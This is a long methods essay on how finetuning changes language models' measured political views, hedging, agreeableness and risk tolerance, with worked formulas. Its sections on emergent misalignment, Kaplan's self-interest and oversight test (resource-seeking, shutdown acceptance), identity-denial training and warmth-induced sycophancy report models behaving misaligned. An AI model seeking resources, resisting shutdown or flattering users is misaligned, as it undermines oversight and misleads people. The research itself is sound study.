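Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between counting extreme answers and averaging ordinary ones. Betley and colleagues counted seriously misaligned answers, and a secure-code model can give none of these even if many of its milder opinions have changed. Econ-Balanced likewise gave no extreme answers to the open prompts but shifted slightly on all ten ideological topics. A control that gives no extreme answers shows that finetuning as such didn't cause the extreme behaviour, but finetuning may still have changed the control's opinions.

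The choice of model probably also matters. In GPT-4.1, the slanted economics data affected the average score much more than the balanced data did, but in Gemma-3 12B, the balanced data moved the judge's score further than the right-leaning data. The Political Compass study found large effects of neutral data in even smaller models. Any training may disturb small models more easily, but the two projects also used different datasets, training settings and questionnaires, so size is only one possible reason. Larger models can also react strongly to neutral data, since GPT-4o's moral ratings changed substantially after training on secure code.

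The closest evidence for the firm with the HR assistant is less complete than the economics results. Graham and colleagues trained a model on slanted HR answers, but not on neutral ones or ones with the opposite slant. The balanced finance answers barely moved GPT-4.1, so the slant is the most likely cause of the HR model's leftward shift. To confirm this, the firm would need to train models on neutral and right-leaning answers to the same 50 questions, matched in length and tone, and repeat each finetune with several seeds.

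## Taking a position and hedging less

Comparison finetunes can show that the training content changed a score, but not how the answers changed. A finetuned model may agree more with a statement on average because it changed sides, because it states its old view more firmly, or because it gives a view where it used to withhold one. The third premise of the argument requires a change of sides.

### One question, six answers

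Take the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" and a scale from 1 (firmly against) to 5 (firmly for).

| Answer | Position | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, and it should have done so years ago." | For, firm | 5 |
| "On balance I would raise it a little." | For, mild | 4 |
| "I would leave it where it is for now." | In the middle | 3 |
| "Supporters stress poverty, critics stress jobs. It depends on your priorities." | None (hedge) | 3 |
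| "I can't give opinions on political questions." | None (refusal) | 3 or missing |
| "No. It destroys jobs." | Against, firm | 1 |

Three of these answers can get a 3, although only one of them expresses a view. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, draws the same line. An answer that says both sides have real merit counts as a position if the system presents it as its own view, whereas a list of both sides' arguments does not. (Timoneda groups such lists with refusals, which this terminology counts separately.)

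Hedging and refusal can change independently. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), training lowered a model's refusals from 4 to 0 percent, but the share of answers that volunteered opposing perspectives when the user had asked for one side rose from 39 to 43 percent. If no answer did both, the combined rate would have stayed at 43 percent.

Researchers often give the middle score to answers that contain no view. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared 66 language models with Swiss members of parliament on a policy questionnaire and scored every unreadable answer as the neutral midpoint. This method makes a model look more centrist the fewer questions it answers, but the paper limited the effect by first dropping the models that refused too often.

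Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity and then asked for the system's opinion. On abortion, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position in 7 percent of its answers, while the other five systems declined in 76 to 100 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash looks moderate if refusals count as 5 on the scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), but when it did take a position, its answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as much as 8.2 for others.

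### Splitting a shift in two

A little algebra separates the effect of hedging from the effect of position. Let h be the share of answers that hedge, each scored 3, and let m be the mean score of the committed answers, those that take a position. The mean of all answers is then

$$M = 3h + (1-h)m = 3 + (1-h)(m-3)$$

With the subscript b for the model before the finetune and f for the finetuned model, the shift is

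$$M_f - M_b = (1-h_f)(m_f - 3) - (1-h_b)(m_b - 3)$$

Adding and subtracting (1 − h_f)(m_b − 3) and collecting terms gives

$$M_f - M_b = (h_b - h_f)(m_b - 3) + (1-h_f)(m_f - m_b)$$

The first term is the effect of hedging less, and the second is the effect of changes in the committed answers. If the share of hedged answers falls from 0.8 to 0.3 while the committed answers average 4 both times, the mean rises from 3.2 to 3.7. The first term is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second is zero, so the whole rise comes from less hedging. On a five-point scale, many papers would report a rise that large as a clear change in the model's opinions.

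The sign of the first term depends on which way the model already leaned. If the committed answers had averaged 2, the same drop in hedging would have lowered the mean by half a point. Less hedging therefore makes a model look more left-wing or more right-wing, depending on its original lean. The two terms can also cancel. If the committed answers had moved from 4 to about 3.3 while hedging fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the mean would have stayed at 3.2, and a researcher looking only at the mean would have missed both changes.

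When hedging and position both change, there is more than one way to divide the total shift between them. Suppose hedging falls as before and the committed answers rise from 4 to 4.5. The total shift is 0.85, and the formula assigns 0.5 to hedging and 0.35 to position. If the hedging effect is measured at the finetuned model's lean instead, hedging gets 0.75 and position gets 0.10. Researchers should report both versions, since the gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on the arbitrary choice of which model's lean to use.

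The second term also mixes position with firmness. If three quarters of the committed answers agree with a statement, and all of them are mild (4 or 2), their mean is 3.5. If every one becomes firm (5 or 1), the mean rises to 4, although no answer has changed sides. Finetuning can have this effect even with harmless data. GPT-4o, for example, gave far more extreme moral ratings after training on secure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* rules out a failure to follow the rating instructions as the explanation, because the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions each gave 300 correct answers out of 300 on a simple lookup task with the same response format. To show a change of sides, researchers have to report the share of committed answers on each side along with the mean.

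### Different questions before and after

The formula compares the committed answers before the finetune with those after it, but the two sets may cover different questions. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions, and the starting model commits itself on only two, one of them about gay marriage, with a score of 5 on each. The finetuned model gives the same two answers and also commits itself on five harder questions, averaging 3.6. The mean of the committed answers has fallen from 5 to 4, so the second term is −0.7. This looks like a move towards the centre, even though the model hasn't changed its position on either question it answered both times.

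Comparing the models only on questions that both answered removes this illusion, but it also discards most of the data, and the remaining questions are usually the least controversial. The same problem arises within a single question if a model answers it ten times and hedges in some of the answers.

Economists use Lee bounds for a similar problem, and the method fits here if finetuning turned hedges into commitments but never the reverse. Suppose each model gives 100 answers, and the number of committed answers rises from 20 before finetuning to 70 after. Then 20 of the 70 come from occasions when the model would have committed anyway, but we don't know which 20. If the 70 scores are ten 2s, forty 4s and twenty 5s, their mean is 4, the lowest 20 average 3 and the highest 20 average 5. If the starting model's 20 committed answers also averaged 4, the two means are identical, but the true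 average change in position on those occasions could be anywhere from −1 to +1.

Timoneda used these bounds to check the finding that systems adapt their opinions to the user. It held for every system except the two that adapted mainly by answering some users and refusing others, Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalan independence. A stricter check replaced every refusal with whichever extreme score would most weaken or strengthen the result. GPT-5.5's abortion answers moved 0.79 points per step in the user's identity, with bounds of 0.32 and 1.08. For Claude, which refused 92 percent of the time, the estimate was 0.30, with bounds of −2.55 and 2.59. If a model hedges that often before finetuning, researchers can infer almost nothing from the answers where it takes a position about what its other answers would have been.

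### Favourite sports teams

Terry made the coastal-team and Southern-team models from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with four passes through each dataset. Terry then asked both models and the starting model to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for gay marriage, the immigration agency ICE, abortion, the second amendment, immigration, social welfare, the Democratic Party and the Republican Party. The models also rated how big a problem climate change is. Terry chose all nine questions in advance and read the ratings from the probabilities of the five most likely tokens.

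On eight of the nine questions, the starting model put more than 95 percent of its probability on one digit. The finetuned models spread their probability over more digits, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. The shift that the two versions shared had no consistent political direction. For example, both became more supportive of abortion, typically a liberal view, and of the Second Amendment, typically a conservative one.

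The starting model's ratings give some support to Terry's suggestion that finetuning mainly trained the models to state opinions. The starting model usually rated both social welfare and the Republican Party 5, close to the middle of the scale. When Terry asked why it had chosen a number, its replies tended to begin with a disclaimer that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The prompt allowed only a single digit, so a 5 was the closest it could come to hedging. The starting model also gave ICE a 5, while both finetuned models often gave it a 0, which is consistent with their having stopped hedging.

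Hedging less doesn't explain why both finetuned models occasionally rated gay marriage 1, because the starting model almost always rated it 9 and wasn't hedging. Terry offers another explanation, that the finetuned models had become less coherent and some of the spread was noise. The reasons the models gave for their ratings were often contradictory or off-topic, especially in the coastal version. Hedging less should move answers away from the middle of the scale, whereas incoherence should spread them out from wherever they were. Terry's results show some of both patterns, but nine questions are too few to tell how much each effect contributed.

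### Models trained to deny being an AI

An identity-steering experiment, posted on an internet forum in 2026, scored position and certainty separately. The experimenter finetuned two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on about 200 questions about what they are. A judge model based 60 percent of the reward on avoiding references to being an AI, 20 percent on engaging with the question and 20 percent on coherence. The reward didn't specify who the models should claim to be. Mistral usually claimed to be Maria, a Catholic with an immigrant background, while Llama claimed to be various outdoorsy, working-class Americans, often a park ranger called Emily.

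The experimenter asked each model 40 questions before and after training. Five were factual controls, and the other 35 covered religion, immigration, the environment, guns, labour and other divisive topics. The judge rated each answer's position from 1 (conservative) to 5 (progressive) and its certainty from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (direct), and the experimenter averaged three runs. Before training, both models avoided direct answers to political questions. Afterwards they answered directly in every category and scored as more progressive on most topics.

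The certainty score shows that hedging fell, but it doesn't remove the effect of hedging from the position score. On a scale from conservative to progressive, a judge will probably give a 3 to an answer that expresses no view. If the starting models hedged most of the time and leaned slightly left when they didn't hedge, the first term of the formula predicts a progressive shift even if their positions didn't change. The experimenter could check this with the existing ratings by comparing only answers that both versions gave with high certainty.

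One reader of the post suggested that dropping the assistant persona made the models more confident, and that this confidence revealed leftish preferences they already had. Another blamed the reward, because the judge may have favoured a particular kind of answer. The experimenter partly agreed. Before the reward included engagement, the models had settled on flat denials and evasive replies, so the training itself rewarded them for becoming less evasive. The new personas could also have brought their own politics, although both models moved in the same direction with quite different personas. These explanations remain open because there was no comparison finetune that rewarded engagement but left the models' identity alone.

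### Kaplan's replies without a position

A hedge means something different in Kaplan's test of self-interest and oversight than on the political scales. For self-interest, a reply can seek an extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. Hedging therefore lowers the score as much as seeking the resource does, and a model that hedges less may look better or worse depending on whether it declines the resource or seeks it instead.

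In some replies, the model misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of its own. These replies didn't fit any category, but the judge assigned them to one anyway. Kaplan recalculated every self-interest and oversight result without these no-position replies. The table gives the self-interest shifts in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals for the marginal results.

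| Comparison | All replies | Without no-position replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning off: 100% harmful against 0% | −42.9 | −40.4 |
| Llama: 100% harmful against 0% | −30.6 | −28.3 |
| Llama: risky against prudent financial advice | −41.2 | −47.0 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: risky against prudent financial advice | −6.1 (−10.8 to −1.4) | −4.5 (−9.6 to 0.7) |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% harmful against starting model | +5.0 (0.6 to 9.4) | +2.5 (−1.9 to 7.0) |
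| Unmodified Qwen: later server against first | −2.8 (−5.6 to −0.3) | −0.3 (−3.0 to 2.1) |

When replies that take no position are removed, the large shifts barely change, except for one that grows, so these finetuned models did take different positions on their own interests. The three small results are no longer significant. Half of the apparent drop in Qwen's self-interest after finetuning on correct medical advice disappears, as does nearly all of the puzzling difference between two servers running the same weights. A shift of 3 to 6 points on this test can evidently come from differences in how often a model understands the question.

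A drawback of the recalculation is that it removes 24 to 30 percent of the paired replies for Llama and 10 to 17 percent for Qwen with reasoning off. It also keeps genuine hedges and still counts them as not aligned, so a finetune that turned clear acceptance of shutdown into "it depends on the circumstances" would still register as a shift on the oversight questions. Deciding which replies take no position is also hard. Kaplan reports that the human and AI reviewers disagreed about such replies, and that the oversight results with reasoning on depend on how the scoring treats them.

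### Uncovering a lean or creating one

If a finetuned model takes left-wing positions on questions where the starting model hedged, training may have removed hedging that masked an existing left-wing lean, or it may have created the lean. Both explanations predict the same scores after finetuning, but they make different predictions about the starting model.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides the best evidence that hedging can hide partisan knowledge a model still has. Tam used 84 unfinished sentences to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after its post-training. Before post-training, the model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with a plea for abortion rights. Afterwards, it called the topic complex and listed arguments for and against. In earlier work, Tam had found a direction in the network's internal activations that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members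 of Congress. Post-training reduced the range of the sentences' scores along this direction to less than a quarter of what it had been, but the direction remained. Tam concludes that post-training taught the model not to use its partisan knowledge, without removing it.

This supports the idea of a mask, but there may not be a single political lean behind it. Before post-training, the same model completed sentences in whatever voice they suggested. Its completions included an attack on Medicare for All as a disaster for the American people, a defence of diversity programmes in the federal government, and a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation written in the foundation's own voice. If the identity-steering experiment had simply removed the mask from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's answers might have varied between left and right instead of mostly becoming more progressive. Post-training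 may have given the model a mild lean of its own along with the habit of hedging. Completing open-ended sentences is also different from answering questions, and Tam warns that the scores from before post-training can't be read as partisan positions, because the direction came from the post-trained model.

Forcing a model to choose is a more direct way to test whether a hedge hides a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models questions about social groups with and without the option "Prefer not to answer". Adding this option rarely changed the results by more than 5 percentage points, and when a model did answer, its preferences closely resembled those from the forced choice. In these tests, at least, abstaining hid a preference the model still had. How often a model abstained was also a poor predictor of how biased its other answers were.

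*Mind the Gap* (2026) gives a reason not to generalise from this. It asked 24 models to state their preferences between two options and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They gave one of those answers 48 to 100 percent of the time. The paper argues that a forced choice can impose a preference on a model that has none. Tam similarly objects that the left-wing lean many researchers find with political questionnaires may reflect which answers a model falls back on when it can't give a balanced one. A forced answer is evidence of a lean only if it stays the same when the researcher reverses the options and rewords the question.

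The claim that finetuning uncovered an existing lean is meaningful only if the starting model favoured that side over the other whenever it had to choose. It isn't enough that the starting model *could* have given the new answer. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the hostile persona of a misaligned model can be described as a higher probability for bad tokens that were already possible in the pretrained model. In that sense, almost any finetune uncovers something, because a language model gives nearly every sentence some probability.

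### Unfiltered or unaligned

The same dispute arose over emergent misalignment. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on the insecure-code data, and its answers surprised them. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed compulsory kindness and a network of empathy centres. It also played a convincing drunk and answered a Muslim user's question about God as if it were Muslim too. The researchers concluded that finetuning had broken the controls OpenAI added in post-training, which they compared to a superego, and that the model was reverting to a predictor of human text.

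They tested this by generating 100 responses each from the original and finetuned models to prompts where people and chatbots tend to answer differently. These included asking the model to act drunk, asking what excites it most, and telling it that the user was a devout Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Jedi who wanted its view of God. The original GPT-4o then estimated the probability that a human wrote each response. It rated the finetuned model's responses as far more likely to be human-written, with a significant difference for every religion except Jedi.

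A member of the original team replied that the test lacked the most important comparison, with the models finetuned on secure code and on insecure code for teaching. All the finetuned models had become less coherent, so the secure-code model might also have sounded more human. In another reply, the team pointed out that the insecure-code model still explains photosynthesis like a normal chatbot. The researchers behind the replication agreed that the comparison was worth making and listed results that their account can't explain. For example, the secure-code model lost coherence without becoming misaligned, and training on numbers with evil associations also misaligned models.

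Later evidence weakens part of the team's reply. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the starting model gave no misaligned answers, while models trained on insecure code gave them 2 to 5 percent of the time and models trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8 percent. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, but the teaching data clearly did not protect this model. This result fits poorly with the view that the malicious intent behind the code is what matters, and fits better with the view that training on insecure code damages the model's controls regardless of the reason for the code.

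The same results are also hard to explain with the broken-superego account. The insecure-code models became slightly misaligned, but they scored between 93.2 and 94.6 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 92.9 for the starting model. Because they showed no visible loss of coherence, general damage is a poor explanation for their misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports a more direct test on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every query and never to refuse harmful ones. If emergent misalignment were only the removal of safety training, finetuning should have changed this version little. Before finetuning, it scored 7 percent for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After finetuning on incorrect advice in areas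 such as health, law or car maintenance, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained GPT-4o did after the same finetuning. Correct advice had no such effect on either version.

These results rule out the simplest version of the unfiltered reading, in which finetuning strips away refusals and exposes a hostile model underneath. They don't rule out a milder version. The helpful-only model was still a polite assistant, and finetuning may have eroded that character instead of its refusals. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defends an erosion account like this, and Kaplan adopts it. However, the account must also explain why incorrect advice erodes good behaviour and correct advice doesn't. Once it includes the content of the data, it differs little from the view that the model learned something new from that content.

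A model may sound more human or more outspoken after finetuning even if the finetuning did more than remove a filter on its opinions. To tell what the training content added, researchers need a comparison finetune that makes the model equally outspoken.

### Tests that could decide

The easiest way to test whether a finetuned model's new positions reflect leanings it already had is to question the starting model. Before the finetune, the researcher asks it every question as a forced choice with no middle option, in several wordings and with the options in both orders. Suppose the starting model hedged on 30 of these questions in free text, and the finetuned model takes a side on all of them. If the new answers match the forced choices on 27 questions, the leanings were probably there before. If they match on 16, which is about what chance would produce, the finetune either created the new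 positions or produced them at random.

A high match can still mislead, because a starting model whose forced choices are nearly all left-wing will match any finetune that pushes everything to the left. It is more informative to look at questions where the forced choice goes against the model's general lean, such as a conservative choice on nuclear power by a mostly progressive model. If training only removed the hedging, the finetuned model should become openly conservative on those questions.

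The firm with the HR assistant could also test this idea with a second finetune, on blunt answers about neutral matters. It could write 50 questions about tea, jigsaws and holiday weather, answer each in one opinionated sentence, and train a copy of the starting model on them with the same settings. If this model's political scores moved as far as the HR model's, the firm would have good reason to think that the loss of hedging caused the shift, rather than the slant of the HR answers. Terry's experiment with sports teams comes close to this test, but the teams have regional and political associations, and both datasets were blunt. A third dataset, with noncommittal answers about the same teams, would have shown whether bluntness was responsible.

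The blunt training answers must not convey the opinions under study. Chua gives a similar warning about *Consciousness Cluster*, the experiment that trained GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious. A training answer saying that the model feels angry when someone shuts it down would have taught the model a preference about shutdown, and the model's preferences about shutdown were one of the things the experiment was meant to find out. The experiment also trained a control model to deny being conscious in equally short answers, so answer length can't explain a difference between the two models.

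Researchers can also equalise hedging during the test. If both models must choose from four options with no middle, and both comply, then h is zero for both and the first term of the formula vanishes. Any remaining shift comes from position or firmness. Asking again in free text can also partly equalise hedging, but not with every model. Timoneda's scripted users pressed each system twice for a direct answer, and Google's Gemma 4 still declined to take a side in all 900 of its answers on abortion. The same model readily told users whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so it was able to state a preference but withheld one on abortion.

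### When less hedging is a change of values

Withholding political opinions can express a value. OpenAI instructs its models not to have a political agenda, and Anthropic publishes scores for how even-handedly its models treat the two political sides. Timoneda argues that neutrality is an explicit position on how to handle political speech. A model that tells users an assistant shouldn't steer their vote, and acts accordingly, has a stated value about its own role. If finetuning makes it volunteer opinions on abortion, that value may have changed even if its measured view of abortion has not.

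To test whether a finetune changed a stated value or only a habit, a researcher can ask both the starting model and the finetuned model, in many wordings, "Should an AI assistant tell people what it thinks about abortion?" If the starting model consistently says no and the finetuned model consistently says yes, the finetune changed a stated value, and the researcher should report it as a changed view of the assistant's role rather than a move to the left. If the finetuned model still says no but gives its opinion on abortion anyway, it has lost the habit of withholding its opinion, but its stated value hasn't changed.

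"It depends" can also be a considered answer. Many thoughtful people would give it if asked whether a doctor should ever lie to a patient, and then explain what it depends on. A model that moves from such an answer to a flat yes has given up a moderate position, and scoring the earlier answer as a hedge would hide that change. The judge's instructions should therefore distinguish answers that say what the decision depends on from answers that only report that people disagree.

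On other questions, a balanced answer is itself a position, even if it isn't meant as one. Examples are giving arguments for and against Nazism, or accepting shutdown only under certain conditions. If a model condemns Nazism or accepts shutdown outright after finetuning, its stated values have changed, and most people would say for the better. Researchers need to decide before the finetune which questions belong to this group, because a midpoint score of 3 on them reflects a substantive position.

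## Agreeableness and risk tolerance

Small shifts in agreeableness and risk tolerance are especially easy to misread, because both scores depend heavily on how a model phrases its answers. A model that drops its disclaimers can look kinder, and one that drops its warnings can look bolder, even if its positions have not changed. A questionnaire meant to measure agreeableness can also measure closely related traits by mistake.

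### Agreeableness and its neighbours

Agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits in psychology, covers kindness, trust and cooperation. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I sympathise with others' feelings". Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated opinions even when they are wrong. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions.

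Any of these can change without the others. After finetuning, the firm's HR assistant might write friendlier replies but still correct a manager who misremembers the notice period, or it might start accepting the mistake without rating itself as any kinder on a questionnaire. If it starts agreeing both that it trusts people and that it distrusts them, it has become more acquiescent, and those answers don't measure its trust.

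### When the disclaimers disappear

Suppose a questionnaire asks a model how well "I sympathise with others' feelings" describes it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very well). Before finetuning, the model replies in 60 of 100 answers that as an AI it has no feelings, and the researcher records each of these as a 3. The other 40 answers average 4.5, so the mean is 3.6. After finetuning on chatty replies that never mention being an AI, the model rates itself in all 100 answers, again with an average of 4.5. Its agreeableness score has risen by 0.9 points only because it no longer gives the disclaimers.

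A shift of 0.9 points is large by human standards. The figures in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* imply that people's agreeableness scores have a standard deviation of about 0.64 points on a five-point scale, so a rise of 0.9 would move a person from the middle of the population to roughly the 92nd percentile.

The rise is even larger if the starting model rates the statement 1 on the grounds that it has no feelings. A researcher can avoid much of the problem by asking about conduct, such as whether the model would acknowledge a user's distress before giving advice, because a model can answer that without claiming to feel anything.

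### The reverse-wording check

A more acquiescent model, meaning one more inclined to agree with any statement, scores as more agreeable whenever "yes" is the agreeable answer. To detect this, researchers pair each statement with its opposite. For example, a model might say yes to "Most people deserve a second chance" 60 percent of the time before finetuning, and to "Most people do not deserve a second chance" 50 percent of the time. After finetuning, the figures are 70 and 60 percent. A researcher who used only the first statement would report a 10-point shift towards forgiveness, while one who used only the second would report the reverse.

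Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give formulas that separate the two effects. A position pushes the answers to a statement and its opposite in different directions, whereas acquiescence pushes both in the same direction. Measured from the middle of the scale, the estimates are therefore

$$\text{position} = \frac{R_f - R_r}{2}, \qquad \text{acquiescence} = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - m$$

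where R_f is the average answer to the original statements, R_r the average answer to the reversed ones, and m the middle of the scale, here 50 percent. In the example, the position is (60 − 50)/2 = 5 points before finetuning and (70 − 60)/2 = 5 points after it. Acquiescence rises from 5 to 15 points. The model's view of second chances has not changed, but it says yes more often.

If agreement with the opposite had fallen from 50 to 40 percent instead, the position would have risen from 5 to 15 points and acquiescence would have stayed at 5. If agreement with the opposite had stayed at 50 percent, each estimate would have risen by 5 points.

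Both estimates combine four noisy percentages, so they need many answers. With 100 independent answers to each wording from each model, each change has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The 10-point rise in acquiescence is then barely significant, and the 95 percent interval for the change in position runs from about −9.5 to 9.5 points, which is too wide to show that the position stayed the same. With 1,000 answers to each wording, that interval shrinks to about −3 to 3 points.

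If the model is also allowed to hedge, the researcher has to count disagreement as well as agreement, because a model that stops hedging can agree more often with both wordings and also disagree more often with both. A researcher who counted only agreement would mistake this for acquiescence.

The check also requires a true opposite, which can be hard to write. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tried to reverse a survey item about families in which the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the home. The reversed version described a couple who share both kinds of work. All the models matched human answers less well on this item, probably because the new wording measured a different opinion. Someone who thinks each couple should decide for themselves could approve of both arrangements without acquiescence.

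### How much acquiescence there is

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 chat models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with a nearly equal mix of original and reversed items, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed more with the agreeable statements tended to agree less with the reversed ones (a correlation of −0.69), but models that agreed more with one set also tended to agree more with the other (+0.61). Five models gave the same number to every item.

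If ρ is this correlation, response bias rather than the trait accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. For agreeableness, that is about 81 percent among the models and 16 percent among people. The other four traits gave similar results. The figure for models describes differences between unrelated models. It doesn't imply that response bias causes 81 percent of a shift after finetuning, because any bias that finetuning leaves unchanged cancels out when the same model is compared before and after. But when one model scores as more agreeable than another on a questionnaire with few reversed items, the difference is more likely to come from response bias than from the trait.

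Better models had less response bias, but still had some. The ten proprietary models had about as much as the typical person on agreeableness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. High internal consistency doesn't rule out response bias. On questionnaires with almost no reversed items, the models' consistency reached levels that psychologists would normally take as evidence of a real trait, but it fell to about zero when the questionnaires were fully balanced.

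The bias can favour either agreement or disagreement. An early test, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all agreed too readily. Meyer and colleagues found models biased in both directions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models 3,394 English questions, mostly about legal texts, in several wordings. When asked to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", GPT-4o rejected the first label 1,265 times. That rose to 1,977 times when the question was "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and 1,918 times when the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

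These questions made the models readier to reject a claim, which describes the results better than Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. GPT-4o's 1,918 rejections in the last version were all answers of "yes", and the other four models also rejected the label more often in both versions. Legal classification may differ from opinion questions in this respect, but researchers should expect finetuning to move acquiescence in either direction.

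### Flattering answers and extreme answers

Reversed statements do not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to choose whichever answer looks good. A model that favours flattering answers will agree that it sympathises with others and disagree that it is indifferent to them, just as a kind model would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* found that models gave more flattering answers when each prompt contained more items. GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 with one item per prompt to 4.41 with 20. Rewording all the items in reverse only roughly halved this kind of shift across the five traits. Researchers therefore need to put the same number of items in each prompt before and after finetuning.

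Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a more direct remedy. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play 50 characters with known personalities. The models filled in a questionnaire as each character twice, once honestly and once with the instruction to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all five traits in all nine models.

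Okada and colleagues then paired the same statements so that the two in each pair sounded equally desirable but measured different traits, and asked which fitted better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired version recovered the characters' assigned personalities somewhat less accurately, partly because it collected half as many answers.

If finetuning raises a model's agreeableness score on ratings but not on matched pairs, it has probably taught the model to describe itself more favourably. Before concluding this, researchers should check that the pairs can detect a known difference in agreeableness, such as one between two assigned characters.

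A preference for extreme ratings can also look like a change in the trait. If a model rates every agreeable statement 4 and every reversed one 2 before finetuning, then 5 and 1 afterwards, its acquiescence stays at zero but its estimated agreeableness doubles from 1 to 2 points above the middle of the scale. Yet the model may only have started to favour extreme ratings, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. The disclaimers cause the same problem, because removing them raises the score on agreeable statements and lowers it on reversed ones. Researchers therefore need to count disclaimers and extreme ratings in addition to running the reverse-wording check.

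### Training a model to be warm

Finetuning a model only for a friendlier tone may also make it correct users less. Ibrahim and colleagues collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 message pairs according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They had the chatbots' replies rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve the content, then finetuned five models on the results, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o.

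They then tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models made errors in 4 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to each question, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. About 7 of those points reflect a general loss of accuracy, because the gap was already that large when the user expressed no belief. Only about 4 points reflect an increased tendency to follow the user.

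Tone is the most likely cause of the warm models' higher error rates. For comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general loss of safeguards probably doesn't explain their errors. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The two styles may still differ in ways other than warmth.

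If the firm makes its HR assistant friendlier, the assistant might appear to have different opinions depending on who asks. The logic of the reverse-wording check can help separate its position from its sycophancy. Suppose that before finetuning, the assistant answers yes to "Should managers approve all holiday requests?" 80 percent of the time when the user is in favour and 40 percent when the user is against. The average, 60 percent, estimates its position, and half the gap, 20 points, estimates its sycophancy. If the figures after finetuning are 90 and 30 percent, its position is still 60 percent but its sycophancy has risen to 30 points.

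### Lotteries, advice and self-description

Researchers can measure a model's risk tolerance from its choices between lotteries, its advice to users or its description of itself. Finetuning may not change all three scores in the same way.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments by replying with a single letter. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and option B has an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. If a chooser values each option at its expected return minus λ times its variance, where λ measures risk aversion, then A is worth 0.05 − 0.01λ and B is worth 0.12 − 0.04λ. The two are equal when λ is about 2.3, so a more risk-averse chooser takes A and a less risk-averse one takes B.

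All twelve models were risk-averse. They ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list, or adding a clearly inferior third option, changed how strongly they preferred it. Even a small change of this kind can reverse a model's choice when it is nearly indifferent between two options. A small shift in lottery choices after finetuning may therefore come from a new preference for an option's letter or position.

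Researchers can separate risk tolerance from a preference for one answer position by putting the risky option first (A) in half the problems and second (B) in the other half. Suppose the starting model takes the risky option 50 percent of the time in either position, and the finetuned model takes it 40 percent of the time when it is A and 70 percent when it is B. Risk-taking has risen by 5 percentage points on average, and the model has gained a 15-point bias towards B. A test that always labelled the risky option B would show a 20-point rise in risk tolerance.

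A model has much more room to change its manner when giving advice than when answering a lottery question with one letter. Suppose a user with £20,000 in savings asks about a share index fund. The starting model recommends investing half, explains that markets can fall sharply and suggests talking to an adviser. The finetuned model writes, "Put half of it in the fund." A judge scoring risk tolerance from 1 to 5 might give the first answer a 2 and the second a 4, although both recommend investing £10,000. One-letter lottery answers contain no warnings, so a finetune that only removes warnings won't change them.

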